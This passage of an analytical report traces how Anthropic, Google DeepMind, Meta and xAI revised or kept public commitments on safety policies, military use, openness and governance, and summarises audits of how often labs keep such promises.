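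These are the clearest breaches in the company's record, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic published them. Anthropic changed its practice to address the gaps in technique, which it began tracking. For the other three, it changed or clarified the rule, for instance by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. There were decent reasons for each edit, but a reader could already have seen in 2024 that the company tended to revise rules when they became awkward.

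Anthropic left two other changes out of that version's changelog. It dropped its promises to plan its finances around a possible pause and to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. It acknowledged dropping the second promise five months later, in the changelog for version 2.1, explaining that capabilities do not develop in neat levels.

### The safeguards of May 2025

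The policy's first serious test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company could not show that the model had crossed the biological weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The safeguards also limited how fast data could leave the company's network, so that stealing a large model would take longer.

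According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into the live product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get the cloud companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. He believes Anthropic would not have done this work without something like the RSP, though he is unsure that this particular protection was worth so much effort. Anthropic later called the cost reasonable, so the episode shows the company accepting a moderate burden to keep its word.

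Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet eight days earlier. Until then, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users misusing the model, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has collaborated with Anthropic, thought this might be a significant reduction in the required security. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered even technical employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic announced the change, but it settled the disagreement in a way that made its own deadline easier to meet.

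### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of this with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop if the required safeguards are not ready | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them |
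| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that can do AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, starting when a model could replace a junior researcher | One higher threshold, with no promise of such a case |
| Risk assessment | Reports tied to particular thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
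| Future safety work | Safeguards tied to future capability levels | A public Roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic kept the officer responsible for the policy, the channel for staff to report violations, and the requirement that its board approve amendments. It also began requiring outside review of Risk Reports, but only for "highly capable" models and only when the public version is heavily redacted. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model mainly because competitors are creating similar risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

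GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could loosen if competitors were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors are strict or far behind. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with references to cyberattacks, without explaining why in the policy.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's first reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous, and it gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments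 and rivals to act. Ambiguous results were unlikely to persuade them, especially when the US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth.

It also argued that no company could provide the highest level of protection alone. It cited RAND, a research institute, which had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no way to secure the models by then without a pause that might last for years, and he thought some competitors would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

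Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His worry is easy to understand given that, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. The company conceded that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that the decision depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when launching the previous model.

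This argument is persuasive, but its implications are broader than Anthropic might want, because any company that decides for itself whether it has triggered a burdensome rule will feel the same pressure. Two possible remedies are to remove the burden or to let outsiders decide whether the rule has been triggered. Anthropic only partly adopted the second.

GovAI's two authors disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company will largely assess its own work. They would have liked some firm promises that are easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, they value the new reports, and they note that the company did not lower any protection already in place. They conclude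 that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise one would not follow, and that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. Anthropic had already loosened its rules on government work in June 2024, when it announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Amodei until the end of that week to agree.

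Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while the case continued.

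The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The label was a much greater threat because it could drive away other companies that do business with the military. The refusal won Anthropic many new users, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that weekend, but the company could hardly have counted on that.

In a single week, the same leaders gave up one well-known commitment and kept another under direct threat from the government. Differences between the two commitments seem to explain this better than a general tendency by Anthropic to keep or break its word. Anthropic could keep its limits on military use by refusing to sign, and it could roughly foresee the consequences. The commitment it gave up might have required a pause lasting years, and the value of that pause depended on what competitors did.

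### Holding back Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and declined to put it on general sale. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up selling its best model to most of its customers, but the model was expensive to run and the announcement was good publicity.

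Anthropic stated that the RSP had not required this decision. It had removed the policy's references to cyberattacks six weeks before they became the first danger serious enough to make it withhold a model from general sale. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It is also a reason not to treat the policy's text as a complete guide to what they will do.

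### The policy after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- Version 3.2, also in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers.
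- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now had to be able to replace scarce world-class experts, where before it had only to give significant help to a capable team.
- Version 3.4, in July, changed the AI research threshold again and reduced the number of employees entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

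Some of these changes made the policy stronger and others weaker. Anthropic announced all of them.

The company has also met some of its new goals. It launched its planned long-shot security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays to look for such flaws, and Anthropic judged the comparison itself.

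The AI research threshold mattered most. By July, Anthropic counted it as met if AI systems could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency combined, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to count.

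Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, went to METR for outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models in use in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the AI research threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

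In February, GovAI had matched the new threshold to the higher of the two AI research thresholds in the old policy. Karnofsky thought that crossing the higher threshold would have obliged Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed thieves or stop. So Anthropic gave up the pause commitment less than nine months before announcing an event that might have triggered it. This is uncertain because Anthropic had revised the new threshold's definition twice since February, and the old escape clause might have applied.

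The announcement is equally consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid once candour no longer forced it to stop, and with the critics' view that the company removed the promise because it was about to become binding. Anthropic had another reason to be candid, since companies can be legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic at least partly paused anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.4 did not clearly require this, because its promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2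 December, so the pause shows caution under the new policy. Nobody yet knows how long it will last or how much revenue Anthropic will lose.

It is also a pause in releases, which is narrower than the old commitment to stop training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would have no way to check whether Anthropic had come to believe this.

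### What Anthropic asked of lawmakers

Anthropic's position on regulation has moved away from its early statements and back again. In July 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and audits of powerful models during training. A year later, when California considered the safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce safety practices before any harm occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew what the best practices were. After lawmakers amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the company did not formally endorse it. In 2025 he argued for laws focused narrowly on transparency.

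Anthropic justified its new RSP by saying that only collective action would work. GovAI complained in early 2026 that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should have been lobbying more. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he proposes laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with employee-level access. Anthropic had committed to this on its own earlier in the autumn, and had begun working with such evaluators by the time he wrote.

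### Money from the Gulf

In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic, citing national security, had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt FTX was selling. That October, Amodei argued in an essay that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

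Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led the next one in February 2026. Amodei had explained the change to employees, but the public learned of it from a leak. He had also acknowledged that investors gain some soft power over a company that hopes to raise more money from them. He planned to accept money without conditions and refuse any that the investors requested. There is no public evidence that they have gained influence, though this kind of influence would be hard to see from outside.

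### The exit agreements

In July 2024, two months after the row over OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had made similar ones. Some departing employees had agreed not to criticise the company or reveal this promise. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that such terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that it had already begun removing them. He said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this.

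Habryka disputed that description, and Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, so McCandlish's account was wrong about at least one agreement. The RSP now bars the company from using such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist. Both labs changed their practice in the same year, after outsiders exposed it or were about to, which suggests that the problem stemmed more from how technology companies usually treat departing employees than from either founding team.

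### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and since 2023 its main safeguard against shareholder pressure has been the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company gave the Trust the right to elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The Trust's appointees did not make up a majority until April 2026.

The papers Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 keep that arrangement and add another. Fortune reported that the Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, will continue to elect most of the directors. A single share held by a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

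Public shareholders will therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic put profit first, as the Trust was meant to ensure, but they will also be unable to restrain the founders. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is a reason for caution about the Trust too, because the board there had the legal right to overrule the chief executive and a staff revolt defeated it. Anthropic's Trust has never had a public confrontation with the founders. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow amendments to it.

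## The records of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic share so much history that similar conduct by the two may only reflect the habits of one group of people. The other three labs started differently. DeepMind was a start-up that tried to set conditions for its buyer. Meta was already one of the world's richest companies when it made its promises about AI, and xAI's founder had fallen out with OpenAI.

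### What DeepMind asked of Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, obtained a pledge that Google would never use the company's AI for military or weapons purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that to the best of his knowledge Google had not made the highest offer, and that DeepMind chose it partly because of the promised board. If he is right, the sellers accepted less money to get these conditions.

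The public learned of the board through a leak. Hassabis said in January 2016 that it had met and was mostly educating its members. A year later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed. Google may have kept this promise, but no outsider could tell whether the board ever restrained anyone.

DeepMind's founders then tried to get a stronger safeguard. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) takes this account from Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Singh's *What's going on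 at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

As far as anyone has shown, Google never promised DeepMind independence, so refusing it was not a departure from a commitment. But the refusal left DeepMind's other conditions dependent on Google's goodwill. Hassabis later told Mallaby that he doubted any oversight board would act well in a real emergency, and that he had decided to earn Google's trust and a say in decisions. Turner (2026), a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes this passage in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and disagrees with it. He argues that an insider comes under the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after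 Google had turned down the alternative.

One early departure involved medical records. DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to share data with its parent company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*. In November 2018, its founders announced that Google would take over the unit that made Streams, an app for hospital staff. They wanted to turn Streams into an AI assistant for doctors and nurses, and said the hospitals would keep control of patients' data. The takeover ended the corporate separation behind the original promise, even if the data stayed where it was.

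### The AI Principles

Google's best-known promise came from a staff revolt. In 2018 thousands of employees petitioned against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyse drone footage, and dozens resigned, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. That June Google published a set of AI Principles, which it called "concrete standards", and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue:

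- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there was a material risk of harm Google could go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

This allowed some military work, though people often remember it as a ban on such work, and Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) describes it that way. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

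For a while, Google lost business because of its AI principles. It let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, though it also lacked some required government certifications.

Google replaced the principles on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Fortune (2025) confirmed that the wording on weapons and surveillance was gone. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the new version, argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It did not mention that Google was removing the list. This is a silent revision by the definition used here, even though Google announced that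 the principles were changing and journalists reported the omission within a day.

Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed", and he told Perrigo that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is partly true. The 2018 document included that test, but only for the first of the four items on its list. The other three were flat prohibitions. Google kept the test and a general commitment to stay consistent with international law, but dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance.

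Hassabis's other reasons were that the world had become more dangerous and that anyone could now download capable AI models. The availability of these models is a decent argument for selling ordinary models to governments, but a weaker one for dropping a promise not to design weapons. Google had also abandoned the 2014 pledge. By 2024 it was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised.

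### Late safety documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them, though they could withhold sensitive commercial information. Google had published its first framework days earlier, well ahead of the deadline.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document that usually summarises a model's tests and risks. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google said the March release was experimental. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

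The Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on each model, so it is hard to call the delay a clear breach. But Google opened the "experimental" model to every user of its Gemini app within days, which is roughly when a safety report becomes useful to the public. If a company can postpone its duties by labelling a model experimental, the commitment does little to limit when it must report.

### Google's defence work since 2025

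Google still turned down some weapons work after it removed the ban. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after getting through the first selection. Google officially attributed the withdrawal to a lack of resources, but according to records Bloomberg reviewed, it followed an internal ethics review.

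On 27 April Google signed an agreement to supply AI for classified military work. A Pentagon official and the company both confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Reuters, relaying reporting by The Information, says the contract permits "any lawful government purpose" (*Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). In it, both sides agree that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Anthropic had refused to give up nearly the same two limits in February. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google said it remained committed to both limits and called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security.

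The deal did not breach Google's 2018 bans, because Google had already removed them. It is harder to reconcile with a separate public pledge that DeepMind and its co-founders signed in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that signatories who stay and build AI for a military that wants such weapons are breaking their word. They could answer that supplying a general-purpose model differs from supporting a particular weapon. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has let Gemini, Google's family of models, select and attack targets by itself, but such evidence may never appear if the work is classified.

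Turner's account also records what people predicted about Google's conduct. Senior managers assured him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo arguing that it would, citing the company's past compliance with the government, its large share of government contracts and the vagueness of the new principles. According to a New York Times report he quotes, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because they feared it would walk away again, as it had from Maven in 2018.

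Turner was right about the signing, and by October Google had not withdrawn. The weak wording of 2025 predicted the company's conduct better than its costly stand of 2018. But this is one case, described by someone who resigned over the outcome, so it is limited evidence.

Google continued to lose staff over the deal. In October 2026, research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over DeepMind's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

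By then Hassabis had given up day-to-day control of DeepMind. He became its chairman in August, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several engineers told Fortune for *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) that they feared for the firewall between DeepMind and its parent, while a Google spokesperson said that DeepMind was keeping its research autonomy. The change probably matters less for forecasting than it first appears, because although Hassabis negotiated the 2014 conditions, Google made the final decision on whether to keep them, and Pichai still runs Google.

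### Meta and open release

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI laboratory in 2013 and published much of its research. It made its most definite promise in July 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1, a language model whose weights anyone could download. He wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He argued that developers could adapt such models and keep their data private, that outsiders could find and fix flaws, and that Meta would never depend on a competitor's closed platform.

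He also explained why Meta could release its models without much harm to its business. The company did not make its money by selling access to models, and he expected competition to stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away a large advantage.

The commitment was looser than the letter's title suggests. Llama's licence restricted very large competitors and some uses, so many software developers denied that Llama was open source. That April, Zuckerberg had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. Meta's February 2025 safety framework made a similar reservation for high-risk models.

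Zuckerberg hedged further in July 2025, when he wrote in an essay on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" for safety reasons. He told investors on a call the same day that his thinking had not really changed, since Meta had never released everything. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that releasing those might mainly help competitors.

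In April 2026, 21 months after the letter, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, but did not publish its weights. It said it hoped to open later versions. Meta did not hide that the model was closed, and it had never promised to open every model, so this was a departure but not a breach.

Zuckerberg had reserved safety in advance as a reason to withhold models, but not the risk of helping competitors, which he had argued in 2024 didn't matter much. Meta's circumstances then changed. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed many developers, and it went on to spend billions of dollars on new staff and data centres. Giving models away is easier for a company that treats them as a cheap way to weaken its rivals than for one that needs a return on them. This explanation is inferred from the timing, and Meta has not offered it itself.

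Meta did keep to open release for a while. It published the weights of the largest version of Llama 3.1, even though that model had been very expensive to train, and it published Llama 4 the following year.

Meta's terms for Llama prohibited military applications from July 2023. Sixteen months later, in November 2024, Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, saying that it wanted to support the security and economic interests of the United States. Days before, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model. The ban could not stop someone who had already downloaded the weights, so it mainly restrained users who were willing to obey Meta's terms.

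### xAI

Elon Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form much like Anthropic's. The company had given up that status by 9 May 2024, without announcing the change or giving a public reason. CNBC found the change in state records and reported it in August 2025.

The timing suggests a link with fundraising, since xAI announced a $6 billion investment round later that May, but investors also put large sums into benefit corporations, including Anthropic. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for turning a charity into a business, and his critics saw the change at xAI as hypocritical. The cases differ because xAI had never been a charity or taken donations. Still, xAI changed its status more quietly than OpenAI restructured.

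xAI published its safety framework late. At the Seoul summit, it had promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. On 10 February it released a draft that covered only models not yet in development, and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that xAI had missed that deadline. In July, xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model to that point, with no public safety report. It published the framework on 20 August.

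xAI missed a deadline it had set for itself, which is about as clear an example of failing to meet a commitment as this field offers. The failure was modest, since xAI did complete the work three months late.

Musk's record on openness is better. In March 2024 he said that xAI would release Grok's weights within a week, and it did. In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which newer models had already replaced.

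On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI. Musk argued that AI would need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply, and that data centres should therefore be put in orbit. The merger broke no structural promise, because xAI had already dropped the only one it had made, but it put xAI's safety policies inside a much larger business with other priorities, as Google's acquisition of DeepMind had done in 2014. However, Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, so he could change those policies both before and after the deal.

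### Five labs compared

The table lists eight prominent commitments that the five labs weakened or dropped. This small sample was picked by hand from already known departures, so it cannot show how often labs keep their promises.

| Lab and commitment | Kind | Made | Weakened or dropped | Lasted | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no military use of DeepMind's AI | Military | January 2014 | By 2024 | About 10 years | Government demand |
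| OpenAI: non-profit with no investors | Profit | December 2015 | March 2019 | 3 years 3 months | Cost of computing |
| Google: no AI for weapons or for surveillance outside international norms | Military | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months | Government demand, rivalry with China |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns | Profit | March 2019 | October 2025 | 6 years 7 months | Investors wanting ordinary shares |
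| xAI: benefit corporation status | Purpose | March 2023 | By May 2024 | At most 14 months | Possibly fundraising; no reason given |
| Meta: no military use of Llama | Military | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 months | Government demand, rivalry with China |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | Safety | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months | Competitors, lack of regulation |
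| Meta: open release | Openness | July 2024 | April 2026 | 21 months | Competitors, rising costs |

The table includes only promises that have already failed, so its dates can't show whether promises are getting shorter-lived. The four made before 2020 lasted at least three years, and the four made since lasted less than two and a half. But a promise made in 2023 that had failed by 2026 could not have lasted much longer than that, and the promises still in force might last for decades.

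Seven of the eight departures fall between 2024 and 2026, when the technology had become valuable enough for governments to want it and developing it required enormous investment. The concentration is also partly due to there being more labs by then, with more commitments that could be broken.

Military limits provide the best evidence of a common cause. OpenAI removed its general ban in January 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions in June, Meta made its exception in November, and Google deleted its list the following February. Four labs with different founders, owners and business models had loosened the same kind of promise within about 13 months. Each could have had its own reasons, but it would be odd to explain the sequence by the character of four separate chief executives when all four faced the same customer. (xAI had no well-known military restriction to loosen.)

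Broad statements of purpose mostly survived. On the day of DeepMind's reshuffle, Kavukcuoglu told staff that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", according to Axios. Such statements last partly because they rule out few actions, and Google's test of whether benefits outweigh risks has lasted since 2018 for a similar reason.

The labs' conduct diverged in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed any lawful use. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted versions of those terms, and Anthropic refused. This looks like a real difference between labs, of the kind that would justify forecasting each one separately, but the labs made their decisions in somewhat different positions. Anthropic had to decide before anyone knew what would come of the government's threat to punish a refusal. Google signed two months after the government punished Anthropic, while fighting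 the same government in court over antitrust.

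## Audits of what labs promised and did

The departures compared in the last section had to be hand-picked, because nobody keeps a full record of what the labs have promised. Several groups of researchers have built partial records by listing every promise in a document and scoring them all, including the ones that were kept. Most of the evidence is still what companies choose to publish about themselves.

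### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The eight commitments are loosely worded, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. For example, the promise to secure model weights became three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company scored one on an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met it, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

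The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. The averages differed a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Reporting what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave before release) | 35% |
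| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The difference equals the three points that their detailed score table gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, although their text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. Either figure is the lowest of the eight scores.

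A zero means only that no public evidence was found, so its weight as evidence depends on the commitment. Companies had promised to publish reports on their models, so a missing report is fairly good evidence that they did not follow through. They had not promised to publish reports on their security, so a zero on model weight security is almost no evidence that they broke a commitment. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those that already existed, and some of the 16 companies may never have released one.

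A score of one can mislead too. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Eight companies that made no image or audio models still got full credit for marking such content. Without those scores, the average falls from 53% to 50%, by this report's own calculation. OpenAI's 83% also covers the year in which it closed its Superalignment team and removed its general ban on military use, so a company can score highly while departing from other promises.

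The pattern across indicators is more useful for forecasting than the ranking of companies. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got credit for helping citizens understand AI. We would expect this pattern if companies mostly keep the promises that suit their business. But Wang and colleagues could not know what the companies would have done without signing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect companies' existing practices more than their willingness to keep promises.

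### What happens to promises when companies rewrite them

Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their data can't show whether promises last. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared successive versions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions, including commitments that appear only in the newer text. He counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds the company, what the company must disclose, or what happens as a result.

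Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, Zhu counted 75% as weakenings. He gave every change the same weight, so a slower review schedule counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause. His weakenings include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others. Excluding those changes lowers the share to 70%. The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each is counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%, by this report's own calculation.

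The 75% is the right figure for someone who relies on a particular promise, because new promises on other subjects don't replace that one. Counts can't show whether the frameworks have become weaker overall, because that depends on how much each commitment matters.

Zhu also checked whether companies told their readers about the changes. In the second version of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind described a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the third version the comparison is with "historical rates", without the number or the years. The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but not that this one had become vaguer. Zhu calls this a partial announcement. His strict measure counts it as silent, because readers of the announcement can't tell which way the commitment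 moved. His lenient measure counts a change as silent only if the company's account does not point to it at all.

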